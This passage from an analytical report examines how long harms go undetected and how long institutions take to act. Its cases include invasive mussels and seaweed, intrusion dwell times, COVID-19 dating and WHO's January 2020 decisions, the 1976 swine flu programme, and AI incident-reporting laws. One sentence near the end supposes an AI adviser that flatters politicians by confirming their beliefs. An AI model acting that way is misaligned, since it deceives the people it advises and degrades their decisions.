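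The same team then enlarged the collection to 173 campaigns and used a method that can find thresholds and combinations of factors. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) found that this time reaction time did matter. Success was likely if a campaign began within about four years of the organism's arrival or detection, and unlikely after that. Below 4,905 hectares, 67 percent of campaigns succeeded. Above that size, 33 percent did, but the rate depended heavily on speed. Among these larger campaigns, 47 percent of those that began within 11 months succeeded, compared with 15 percent of those that began later.

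The exact thresholds deserve little weight because they are the cut-offs that best divided these 173 campaigns, and the infested area was unknown for 73 of them.

Both studies counted campaigns that were still running at the end of 2009 as failures. This could exaggerate the importance of size, because a large campaign takes longer to finish even when it is going well. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem. It covered 672 programmes against insects and their relatives, but left out the 167 that were unfinished or had an unknown outcome. Of the remaining 505, 78 percent had succeeded. The infested area still helped to predict which ones succeeded, as did how easy the species was to detect.

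Some of those successes may not have been real. Officials can declare a pest eradicated after two or three generations without a detection, under the international convention that Tobin and colleagues followed in doubtful cases. *The failure of success* examines the oriental fruit fly in California, where officials repeatedly declared it eradicated by such criteria. The flies tended to return to the same places at ever shorter intervals, which suggests that a few had survived undetected. New arrivals could explain some of the outbreaks, but a count of declared eradications can't distinguish them from survivors. The oriental fruit fly accounts for 40 of the 672 programmes, though not all 40 were in California.

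### Black-striped and zebra mussels

On 27 March 1999, divers surveying a marina in Darwin, in northern Australia, found it full of an unfamiliar mussel, at densities of up to 23,650 per square metre. They had searched the same places six months earlier and seen none. The species was the black-striped mussel, a tropical relative of the zebra mussel, and it threatened a pearl fishery worth 40 million Australian dollars.

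Bax and colleagues describe the response in *Turning the Tide*. The territory's cabinet changed the law and approved money on the third day after the discovery. By the fifth day officials had closed three marinas, and no boat could leave. Laboratory tests showed that chlorine, the first choice, needed more than four days to kill every mussel even at a high dose, while copper sulphate took 38 hours. Workers put 187 tonnes of liquid chlorine bleach and 7.5 tonnes of copper sulphate into the water.

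On 12 April divers found no live mussels at their monitoring sites, and officials let some boats go. Four days later someone saw live mussels on one of those boats. The marinas closed again, and a closer search found two live mussels among hundreds of thousands of dead shells. Officials lifted the quarantine on 23 April, 27 days after the discovery, and considered the eradication complete after another year of monitoring. The eradication cost 2.2 million Australian dollars, not counting staff.

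The boats that had already left were a greater danger than the marina. The mussel can breed a month after settling, so the response team treated it like an infectious disease with a 30-day incubation period and traced hundreds of vessels. Fifty-seven fishing boats had sailed shortly before the quarantine to join a fleet of 137. The fisheries authority ordered the fleet to stay at sea until divers had inspected all 57.

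The eradication depended on local conditions as well as speed. Darwin's tides rise and fall by as much as eight metres, so its marinas have double lock gates, which held in both the mussels and the poison. Marina staff also recorded every boat that passed through. Bax and colleagues call this luck, and say that none of the methods they considered would have worked on a population scattered through open water.

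Biologists found zebra mussels in Lake St. Clair, between Lake Huron and Lake Erie, in 1988, probably about two years after a ship had released them with its ballast water. The larvae drift with the current, and there were no gates to contain them. By 1990 the species was in all five Great Lakes. Killing the mussels there would have meant poisoning a water supply for millions of people. Finding them earlier might have helped, but the openness of the lakes probably mattered more than the delay. Virginia later eradicated the species from a flooded quarry, where the water was enclosed.

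### *Caulerpa* in California and the Mediterranean

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a tropical seaweed. A hardy strain bred in aquariums can grow from a small fragment and smother the seabed. In 1984 a patch of about one square metre was growing in the Mediterranean, below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco. A diver could have pulled it out in an afternoon, but nobody did, and scientists later argued about where it had come from and how much harm it would do. By the end of 2000 it affected about 131 square kilometres of seabed in six countries. The area had doubled 27 times in sixteen years, or once every seven months if the pace was steady.

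Divers found the same strain in a lagoon near San Diego in June 2000. Contractors began treating it 17 days later, covering the patches with tarpaulins and pumping chlorine underneath. Officials declared it eradicated in 2006, after spending about seven million dollars.

California responded faster, but it could also learn from what had happened in the Mediterranean. The United States had already listed the seaweed as a noxious weed, so there was no long debate about whether the divers' find mattered. The Darwin team likewise chose its first poisons based on American experience with zebra mussels. In both comparisons, the successful response came second and in sheltered water, so the difference cannot be credited to speed alone.

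### Lag phases

Some introduced species stay rare for decades before they spread, a delay ecologists call a lag phase. Ingo Kowarik studied trees and shrubs introduced to Brandenburg, Germany, and found that those that spread began to do so an average of 147 years after they were introduced.

Exponential growth explains part of this lag, since a population of ten plants that doubles every three years takes thirty years to reach about 10,000. In other cases the growth rate changes. Gardeners in southern Florida planted foreign fig trees for decades, but the trees did not spread because each species needs its own kind of wasp to pollinate it. When the wasps arrived, the figs began to set seed. A warmer climate, a new road or genetic adaptation can end a lag in the same way.

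Lags between a species' arrival and its spread complicate the evidence on reaction time. If a plant sits in one garden for forty years and a council then removes it in a week, the reaction time measured from arrival is 480 months, even though the plant was easy to remove. A few such cases would weaken any measured link between fast reaction and successful eradication.

It is hard to decide which introduced species to remove. A rare foreign plant may be harmless, or it may start to spread once the wasp that pollinates it arrives. Most introduced species never cause serious trouble, so an agency that tried to eradicate them all would waste most of its money. Waiting for proof of harm avoids that waste, but by then the species may have spread too far to eradicate.

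### The cost of waiting

The Californian work hours are the clearest evidence that delay makes eradication take more work, but they come from different infestations at one time, not from a single infestation followed as it grew. Some of the large infestations may already have been large when the department first heard of them. Tobin and colleagues found the same pattern among insects, where the size of the infestation largely determined the cost. How much a programme spent did not predict whether it succeeded, so a bigger budget does little to make up for a larger infestation. Tobin and colleagues had usable costs for only 141 of the 672 programmes.

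Delay can also defeat the purpose of the people who ask for it. In Italy, animal welfare campaigners stopped the eradication of a small grey squirrel population. Clout and Veitch expected later control attempts to kill many more squirrels than the eradication would have.

In October 2024 California state workers found another invasive mussel, the golden mussel, at the Port of Stockton. It was the first known appearance of this Asian freshwater species in North America. Stockton lies in the delta that feeds much of the state's water system, and the mussel soon turned up elsewhere in the delta and in a reservoir to the south. Its larvae drift, as the zebra mussel's do, and there are no lock gates to close to contain them. During 2025 the managers of uninfested lakes concentrated on keeping the mussel out. At Folsom Lake, near Sacramento, boats had to complete a 30-day quarantine before launching.

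## Measuring how long harm goes undetected

Detection lags are hard to measure because usually nobody records when the harm began. The biologists who found zebra mussels in Lake St. Clair in 1988 could only estimate that a ship had released them about two years earlier. People who study new diseases and computer break-ins also know when someone recognised the harm but have to work out when it began from whatever traces survive. The Slammer worm was an exception because its copies hit unused addresses that researchers were already monitoring.

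### Intruders and logs

Security companies call the time between an intruder's entry and discovery the dwell time. To measure it, investigators look for the earliest sign of the intruder in the victim's logs, the records that computers keep of their activity.

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, an investigations firm owned by Google. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

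Defenders have probably improved since 2015, but the median dwell time also depends on what attackers want. In 14 percent of the 2025 cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers, and in ransomware cases the share was 44 percent. A ransom note ends the dwell time on a day the attacker chooses, so an increase in ransom demands can lower the median even if defenders get no better at finding intruders. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, and their median dwell time was 122 days. Mandiant attributes the latest rise mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who also try to stay unnoticed.

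These figures cover one firm's investigations. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a quite different median of three days over 661 cases, 84 percent of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median was two days for customers Sophos was already monitoring and five days for cases handled by its emergency investigators. Neither firm can count victims who never noticed anything.

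Missing logs make dwell times look shorter than they were, because the earliest surviving trace is later than the actual break-in. Sophos found firewalls that kept their logs for only seven days by default, and some that kept them for 24 hours. Intruders also delete logs and disguise changes to files. The error is likely to be largest for the longest intrusions. Mandiant found that intrusions using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, but companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days.

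Even complete logs may not show when the harm began. In 42 percent of the Sophos cases, investigators could tell that the intruder had used compromised login details but not how the intruder got them. Someone may have stolen those details long before anyone used them.

### Mutations as a clock

Viruses pick up small copying errors as they pass from person to person. If these errors accumulate at a steady rate, biologists can compare the genomes of viruses from different patients and estimate when their last common ancestor existed. This method is called a molecular clock.

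Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, used 583 virus genomes from patients in China to date the viruses' common ancestor. They estimated that each position in the genome changed 0.00079 times a year on average. The genome has about 30,000 positions, so a chain of infections gains roughly two changes a month. They dated the common ancestor to about 9 December 2019, with a plausible range from 17 November to 20 December.

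That was too late to be the first infection. The earliest case in the scientific literature dates from 1 December, and newspapers had described Chinese government records of cases going back to 17 November. The estimate was late because some early chains of infection died out before anyone took a sample. Suppose the first patient infected two people, and only one of them passed the virus on. Every later virus would descend from the one in that person, so the clock could not date any earlier infection.

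To estimate the missing time, Pekar and colleagues simulated epidemics, each starting with one infected person. The median gap between the first infection and the common ancestor was eight days, though in some runs it was more than 40. They then kept only the combinations of clock date and gap in which someone was already ill by 17 November, the date from the newspaper reports. This raised the median gap to 37 days and put the first infection in Hubei at around 4 November. When they used the 1 December case instead, the estimated date of first infection was 17 November. Cases in the simulations doubled every 4.1 days, so trusting the newspaper reports lengthens the estimated lag by about three doublings.

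A molecular clock can also give a date that is too early. *Non-Molecular-Clock-Like Evolution following Viral Origins in Homo sapiens* describes simulations of the 2003 SARS virus evolving unusually fast just after it entered humans. In these simulations, assuming a constant rate of evolution put the origin about 45 days before the true first case. The rate is also hard to measure early in an outbreak. According to *Purifying Selection Determines the Short-Term Time Dependency of Evolutionary Rates*, genomes from the first two months of the COVID-19 pandemic differed too little to give reliable rates.

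*Rooting and Dating Large SARS-CoV-2 Trees by Modeling Evolutionary Rate* notes that published estimates date the common ancestor of SARS-CoV-2 to as early as mid-August 2019. But *An Evolutionary Portrait of the Progenitor SARS-CoV-2 and Its Dominant Offshoots*, which also drew on genomes from outside China, dates the first human infection to between late October and mid-November, close to Pekar and colleagues' result.

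### Tree rings

The emerald ash borer is an Asian beetle that kills ash trees. In 2002 biologists identified it as the reason ash trees were dying around Detroit, but they did not know how long it had been there or where the infestation had started.

In *Dendrochronological reconstruction of the epicentre and early spread of emerald ash borer* (2014), Siegert, McCullough and colleagues used tree rings to date the deaths of ash trees. Between 2004 and 2006 they took thin cores of wood from dead, dying and healthy ashes on a grid covering 1.5 million hectares, with sampling points 2.4 or 4.8 kilometres apart. Trees in the same region form wide rings in good years and narrow ones in bad years, so researchers can match the pattern in a dead tree to a sequence of known dates and find the last year in which it grew.

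The first trees the beetle killed had died by 1997. Since beetles have to multiply before they can kill a tree, Siegert and colleagues concluded that the species had arrived by the early to mid-1990s. It therefore went undetected for at least seven years and perhaps ten or more. Tree rings date the damage precisely, but the time between the beetle's arrival and the first dead tree is an estimate.

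### The 7-1-7 target

Health authorities now have a common yardstick for recent outbreaks. Resolve to Save Lives, a public health organisation, proposed the 7-1-7 target, under which a country detects an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notifies the responsible health authority within one more day, and completes the first response within another seven. WHO's African office has adopted it. The first response consists of seven actions:

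- starting an investigation
- analysing the cases and assessing the risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- treating patients and preventing infection in health facilities
- taking countermeasures in the community
- informing the public
- setting up a body to coordinate the work

The target drew on a study of 296 outbreaks that African countries reported to WHO between 2017 and 2019. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) found that countries took a median of eight days to detect an outbreak and a further three days to notify WHO. Because many dates were missing, the first median is based on 184 outbreaks and the second on 232.

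In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) then tested the target on 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials met the detection target in 54 percent of the events, the notification target in 71 percent, the response target in 49 percent, and all three in 27 percent. The countries chose events with available data to represent the risks they faced, so these percentages don't describe outbreaks in general.

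Thailand has since applied the target on a much larger scale, to 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that, among events with the dates needed to assess each step, 85 percent met the target for detection, 73 percent for notification and 83 percent for response. Only half of the events with complete records met all three. If each step succeeds about 80 percent of the time and the failures are unrelated, roughly half of all events will miss at least one target, so a health service can do fairly well at every step and still often be late.

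### Where the time goes

In the five-country study, notification, the handover between institutions, was seldom the slowest step. It took a median of zero days, compared with six for detection and eight for completing the response. In 80 percent of the events, officials took at least one of the seven actions within a day of notification. Most of the delay came before anyone recognised the outbreak, or between the first action and the last.

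Bochner and colleagues asked officials what had slowed them down. The most common reason for late detection, given in 12 of 41 cases, was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Slow laboratory confirmation accounted for another four. Late responses had more to do with money and supplies. Nine of the 56 reasons concerned getting resources, and seven concerned shortages of protective equipment, medicines or other countermeasures.

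Delays varied between diseases. Officials took a median of 38 days to detect diseases carried by insects and other vectors, but four to complete the response. For vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles, detection took 16 days and the response 31. Viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola and Lassa fever, took six days to detect and three to respond to. In Thailand, notification was the weakest step overall, but officials reported 90 percent of outbreaks of dangerous or emerging diseases on time, compared with 60 percent of respiratory outbreaks. Neither more laboratories nor better training of health workers will help everywhere, so a country that wants to reduce delays has to find out where they occur.

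### What counts as detection

The eight-day median from Africa and the six-day median from the five countries are not directly comparable because they use different definitions of detection. Impouma and colleagues counted an outbreak as detected when national authorities learned of it, while 7-1-7 counts it as detected when anyone first records the event. If a clinic records an outbreak on day two and the ministry hears of it on day eight, the lag is eight days under the first definition and two under the second.

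The start date can also depend on a threshold, because for a disease that is always present, 7-1-7 counts from the day cases pass an agreed level. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *FAQ* gives the example of a district that investigates malaria when it has 50 or more suspected cases in a week. Weekly cases rise from 25 to 37, 78 and then 152. They pass the threshold in the third week, which ends on 23 April, and officials detect the outbreak nine days later, on 2 May. Malaria had been increasing for at least a week before the official start, but counting from the first case would make no sense in a place that always has some.

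Other rules in the same guide set the date of detection earlier than most people would expect. If a surveillance database shows on 4 February that cases have passed the threshold, but an analyst first looks at it on 6 February, the date of detection is 4 February, and the two days count as slow notification. An outbreak also counts as detected if a doctor reports it as the wrong notifiable disease. Some doctors in Congo mistook Ebola for typhoid in 2026. If they had reported those cases as suspected typhoid, the outbreak could have counted as detected weeks before anyone tested for Ebola.

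Biologists have similar trouble dating the detection of invasive species. The emerald ash borer was found near Moscow in 2003 but not officially identified until 2005, according to *Emerald ash borer biology and invasion history*. Either year could reasonably count as the date of detection.

### Missing and unusual cases

Recent data can miss long lags. An outbreak that began in December 2019 could appear in Impouma and colleagues' study only if someone found it within weeks, while one that began in January 2017 had almost three years to be detected. This bias makes detection seem to get faster over time. The median lag fell from 14 days for outbreaks that began in 2017 to four for those that began in 2019. Three-quarters of the measured lags were 28 days or less, so the bias should mostly affect the last month or two of 2019 and probably can't explain the whole fall. But the share of outbreaks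 with usable dates also dropped, from 73 to 54 percent, and those with missing dates may have been detected more slowly.

*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers 134 of Liberia's 138 public health events between January 2024 and June 2025. Officials met the detection target in 97 of those 134. The paper omits the other four events, mainly because of severe laboratory delays. Omitting them hardly changes the overall result, but it removes some of the cases most useful for learning what goes wrong.

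Famous disasters mislead in the opposite direction, by making detection seem slower than it usually is. In West Africa's Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, three months passed between the first case and the identification of the virus, according to Jean Louis, Nichols and colleagues, in *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework*. In Congo in 2026 the delay was at least six weeks. But in Impouma and colleagues' study, the median delay for viral haemorrhagic fevers was nine days, and three-quarters of those outbreaks were detected within 17 days.

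Most introductions of a new virus may not lead to an outbreak. In Pekar and colleagues' simulations, 70 percent died out, typically after infecting a single person, and half of those had done so by the eighth day. When the researchers cut the number of contacts by half or three-quarters to represent a rural area, at least 94 percent died out. Health services would not have noticed most of these introductions, and missing them would have done little harm. Counting them as detection failures would make surveillance look ineffective, but studying only the viruses that caused pandemics hides how often a virus dies out without any response.

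The median still understates the danger, because the outbreaks that take longest to detect cause most of the harm. An outbreak that doubles every week is about seven times as large on day 28 as on day 8. A country could halve its median lag by finding ordinary cholera outbreaks sooner and be no better protected against a disease its doctors don't recognise.

### Lags counted in doublings

Whether a seven-year lag is a worse failure than an eight-week one depends on how much the harm grew during each. The next table estimates that growth by dividing each lag by a doubling time. The last column was calculated for this report and does not come from the studies.

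| Case | Detection lag | Doubling time | Lag in doublings (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, 2003 | up to 1 hour | 8.5 seconds | about 16, then no targets left |
| Median African outbreak, 2017–2019 | 8 days | 4.1 days, assumed | 2 |
| COVID-19 in Hubei, 2019 | 6 to 8 weeks | 4.1 days | 10 to 14 |
| Emerald ash borer, Michigan | 7 to 10 years | about 7 months | 12 to 17 |
| Intrusion into a company, 2025 | 14 days | none | not applicable |

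The African outbreaks involved many diseases with different growth rates, so the table shows what their median lag would mean for a disease that spread as fast as COVID-19 did in the simulations. The beetle's doubling time is a rough estimate from Siegert and colleagues' measurements of how fast tree deaths spread. The edge of the affected area advanced by 3.84 kilometres a year from 1998 to 2001 and by 12.97 kilometres a year from 2001 to 2003. If the area were a circle that started from a point in 1998, its radius would have grown from about 11.5 to 37.5 kilometres between 2001 and 2003. Its area would have increased more than tenfold, or doubled every seven months. Outlying colonies were merging with the main one during those two years, so the beetle may have spread more slowly before then.

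The beetle went unnoticed for at least 45 times as many days as the virus, but for about the same number of doublings. A likely reason is that people noticed both through the damage, which becomes visible only at a certain size. Pekar and colleagues' simulations showed no increase in hospital admissions until mid- to late December, so doctors who relied on seeing an unusual number of very ill patients could hardly have noticed the virus much sooner. To find such a harm after two or three doublings, someone would have to look for the virus or the beetle itself, before there were many patients or dead trees.

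Dividing the length of the undetected period by a doubling time gives the number of doublings only if the harm spread at that rate during that period. Ebola cases in Congo rose by 60 percent in four weeks in August and September 2026, doubling about every 41 days. At that rate, cases would have doubled only about twice in the roughly three months before the outbreak was declared. But WHO counted almost 600 suspected cases within days of the declaration, and reaching that number from one case takes about nine doublings. Even if many of those people turned out not to have Ebola, the disease must have spread much faster before the response began.

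The number of cases at discovery is therefore a useful check that doesn't require a start date. Pekar and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1,000 people in Wuhan had caught COVID-19 by the beginning of 2020. That is ten doublings from a single case, at the lower end of the range in the table.

When someone breaks into a company's network, the useful measure is how far the intruder gets before anyone notices. Counting doublings doesn't help, because an intruder usually doesn't multiply. Sophos found that attackers typically tried to reach the server that controls a company's user accounts 3.4 hours after breaking in. When attackers stole data, they took it about 79 hours after the attack began, and defenders detected the attack less than two hours after the theft.

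## How long institutions take to decide

The person who recognises a harm often can't stop it alone. While an institution is deciding, its officials verify the report, find out who has the authority to act, weigh the consequences of a false alarm and issue the order. These tasks overlap, and doubts about one can reopen another. For example, a minister who fears a false alarm will usually ask for more verification.

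An organisation that controls whatever is spreading can decide and act within minutes. CrowdStrike needed no permission to withdraw its faulty update, and did so 78 minutes after releasing it. The officials who wanted to quarantine Darwin's marinas had to wait until the third day for the cabinet to change the law.

### January 2020

The first month of COVID-19 is unusually well documented because WHO's member states later asked for an independent review. WHO's strongest alarm at the time was a declaration of a public health emergency of international concern, which the director-general makes after consulting a committee of outside experts. The dates below come from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), its companion report *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) and WHO's statements.

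| Date | Step | What officials knew |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO learns of the outbreak | 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin in Wuhan |
| 3 January 2020 | WHO formally asks China to verify the reports | 44 cases |
| By 4 January | Thailand activates its emergency operations centre | No known cases outside China |
| 16 January | Viet Nam's deputy prime minister asks for an urgent action plan | One case each in Thailand and Japan |
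| 20 January | Chinese experts publicly confirm that people are infecting each other | Health workers are among the infected |
| 22–23 January | WHO's committee meets, and WHO makes no declaration | 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths in China |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown | 830 reported cases and 25 deaths |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency | 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths in China, and cases in 18 other countries |

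Verification took up most of the month. WHO heard of the outbreak within a day of the Wuhan health commission's urgent notices to hospitals, through an inquiry from Taiwan's disease control agency, a machine-translated article picked up by software that scans the news for signs of disease, and a public bulletin seen by WHO's office in China. But Chinese experts did not confirm transmission between people for another twenty days. Scientists in Wuhan had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, yet no sequence became public until 11 January. Cases doubled every 4.1 days in Pekar and colleagues' simulations. At that rate, infections would have grown about fiftyfold between the day WHO first heard of the outbreak and the Wuhan lockdown.

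WHO had warned that people might be infecting each other, but repeated that it had no definitive evidence. The panel argues that WHO could have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission, a sensible precaution with any new respiratory virus.

By the time the committee met, fear of declaring too early was delaying the decision more than missing facts were. According to WHO (2020), the members knew that the virus was passing between people and had seen an estimate that each case caused 1.4 to 2.5 others, but they were still divided. Several thought it was too early for a declaration, given the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature". The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert and offered to meet again in about ten days.

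The committee met again a week later, and in that week China's confirmed cases rose almost fourteenfold. Much of that rise must have come from testing catching up, since a virus that doubles every 4.1 days grows only about threefold in a week. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) gives 83 cases outside China, while the panel's figure for the same day is 98.

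The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. Declaring it sooner might not have made much difference, because WHO can't order governments to act. Most governments took no concerted action until March, when their own hospitals were filling up. Helen Clark, a co-chair of the panel, conceded in *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe* that with an earlier declaration "we might still have ended up in the same place".

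Some governments didn't wait for WHO. Singapore set up a task force of several ministries on 22 January, the day before it confirmed its first case. The panel notes that most early responders had experience of SARS or the related disease MERS, and found that responses worked best where it was clear who could decide. It compared 28 countries, but that comparison can't separate the effect of quick decisions from the effects of other legacies of SARS, such as practised contact tracers. New Zealand locked down only on 25 March, almost a month after its first case, and still did well.

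### The 1976 swine flu programme

Officials can also decide quickly and be wrong. In February 1976 a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and laboratories identified a swine influenza virus that experts thought was related to the 1918 pandemic virus. Thirteen soldiers had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested that it had infected about 230. On 24 March, about six weeks after laboratories identified the virus, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire US population. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, had argued that a government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

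The epidemic never came, and nobody found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress passed a law making the government liable instead. Vaccination began on 1 October. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Sencer lost his job. Researchers later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred in all.

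In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review requested by the government, Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more in March 1976 than they had to. Manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine, so officials had to order it quickly. But they could have waited until October to decide whether to start vaccinating people. By then the virus had gone more than seven months without causing another outbreak.

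Sencer's side made the serious counterargument that a vaccine in storage protects nobody. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop, and an infection that doubles every three days grows about 25-fold in that time. Reaching everyone would take weeks more. But officials could at least have agreed in March what evidence would make them start or stop vaccinating.

### When waiting is rational

The panel partly blames the inaction of February 2020 on governments' belief that "wait and see" was the cheaper choice. That belief can be reasonable. Suppose a response costs C, the alarm is real with probability p, and waiting for a time w would show whether it is real. If it is, acting now limits the harm to H, while waiting increases the harm by an amount that depends on the doubling time D.

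```
waiting is better if:

(1 − p) × C  >  p × H × (2^(w/D) − 1)
```

The left side is the expected saving from not responding to a false alarm, and the right side is the expected extra harm if the alarm is real.

Suppose a response costs 100 million dollars, the alarm has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a test to check it takes a week. Waiting for the result saves 90 million dollars on average in response costs. If the harm doubles every month, waiting is the better choice unless a real threat would cause more than about 5 billion dollars of harm even with an immediate response. If the harm doubles every three days, that limit falls to about 220 million. An official used to waiting for test results on slow problems may therefore make a serious mistake by waiting on a fast one, even with the same evidence and budget.

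This calculation assumes that waiting a week will bring an answer. In January 2020 the committee waited a week and saw more cases, but its members already knew that the virus was spreading between people. The calculation also leaves out what happens to the people who decide. The public can see the consequences of a false alarm, as Sencer found. If a response succeeds, little happens afterwards, and critics can say that the response was unnecessary.

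Governments also worry about how an alarm will affect trade. In January 2020, WHO advised against travel and trade restrictions. Countries that delay travellers or goods for more than a day must justify it to WHO within 48 hours. These rules protect countries that report outbreaks, since a government that expects closed borders has a reason not to report one. The panel complained that the rules emphasize what countries should avoid more than what they should do.

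### Legal deadlines for reporting

Legislators have tried to speed up institutions mainly by setting deadlines for reports. The deadlines below come from the laws themselves, except for S. 5601, a bill described in The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

| Law | Status in October 2026 | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | In force | 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify WHO | A report reaches national officials; then they finish assessing it |
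| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | In force | 72 hours | An organisation becomes aware of a data breach |
| EU network security directive (NIS2) | In force through national laws | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | An organisation becomes aware of a significant incident |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident |
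| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| US Senate, S. 5601 | Bill in committee | 72 hours | An incident or development poses an acute national security risk |

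The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". S. 5601 would apply only to large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

Almost all of these deadlines start when someone discovers the problem or decides that it counts, so they don't shorten the time before it is detected. M.E.Doc's backdoor went unnoticed for 74 days, and a 72-hour deadline would have started only then. A company can also gain time by being slow to reach a conclusion. American stock market rules require a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rules forbid unreasonable delay in deciding, but an outsider will find such delay hard to prove.

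Companies also have to prepare to meet a short deadline. Tech Jack Solutions, in an article on a 72-hour rule in Illinois's SB 315, claims without giving evidence that most leading AI developers have no established process for reporting an incident to a state official within 72 hours of detecting it. Lawmakers have been shortening deadlines anyway. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, one federal proposal allowed 15 days and a later one, the FRONTIER bill, allows 72 hours.

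Most of these laws don't say how soon anyone must act on a report once it arrives. Under S. 5601, the defence secretary would have seven days to inform two committees of Congress. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a similar process in a House bill. Developers would have seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones. Under that bill, everyone could meet their deadlines and an incident could still be continuing nine days after its discovery.

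The EU AI Act is an exception because it gives national authorities seven days after receiving an incident report to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a product's withdrawal. In an ordinary case, that deadline could still fall 22 days after the provider became aware of the incident.

The United States hasn't settled who could order a dangerous AI model off the market. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release, and a right for companies to challenge the decision. Court review would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would delay decisions unless the government could act first and defend its order in court afterwards. President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign any new AI rules.

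### If events speed up and deliberation does not

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could make all of these delays more harmful. They expect AI systems that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. But people wouldn't think, talk or learn any faster, and elections and treaty negotiations would keep their old timetables.

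If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, while people still made decisions at their usual speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The effect would be the same if technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

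If growth becomes ten times faster, as many doublings will occur during a month of deliberation as now occur in ten months. The forecast of such an acceleration is much less certain than this arithmetic. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches human effort, if current trends continue until then. They also expect slower progress in fields that depend on physical experiments, such as drug development.

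A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on the forecast, because the same imbalance already existed in January 2020. Software found the news from Wuhan within a day, but faster detection did not speed up the later steps, and the formal decision took another thirty days.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help institutions a great deal, and they want governments to remove the rules that keep officials in sensitive posts from using the best models. But some problems may arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. An AI adviser that flatters politicians by confirming their existing beliefs could also make their decisions worse.

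How much AI would help also depends on which part of the decision is slow. In January 2020, it could have shortened verification by translating reports and comparing case counts, but it could not have made officials release a genome sequence they were holding back or given WHO authority over governments. The committee members who thought a declaration premature were weighing its consequences, so better analysis might have changed some minds but would not have removed the trade-off.

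The other response is to make decisions before they are urgent, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend. They doubt that even very capable AI would do much to shorten the years it takes to negotiate new institutions and treaties.

### Deciding in advance

A trigger is an agreement to take a particular action once a particular event occurs. Britain adopted one after its foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. Officials confirmed the disease in livestock on 20 February that year but did not ban the movement of animals nationwide until the 23rd. Afterwards they wrote a contingency plan under which confirmation was enough to start a ban. When the disease returned on 3 August 2007, they imposed one the same day. The 2001 epidemic reached more than 2,000 farms and the 2007 outbreak only eight. The trigger explains only part of that difference, because in 2001 the virus had already spread widely through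 sheep markets before anyone noticed it.

A trigger works only as well as the measurement it relies on. The panel found that some countries imposed lockdowns when cases passed a threshold or hospitals were almost full, and that these lockdowns often lagged behind the epidemic. In early March 2020, official counts were two to three weeks behind the true number of infections, so even a cautious threshold could have triggered action too late. A trigger works better for foot-and-mouth disease, because a single confirmed case is enough to set it off.

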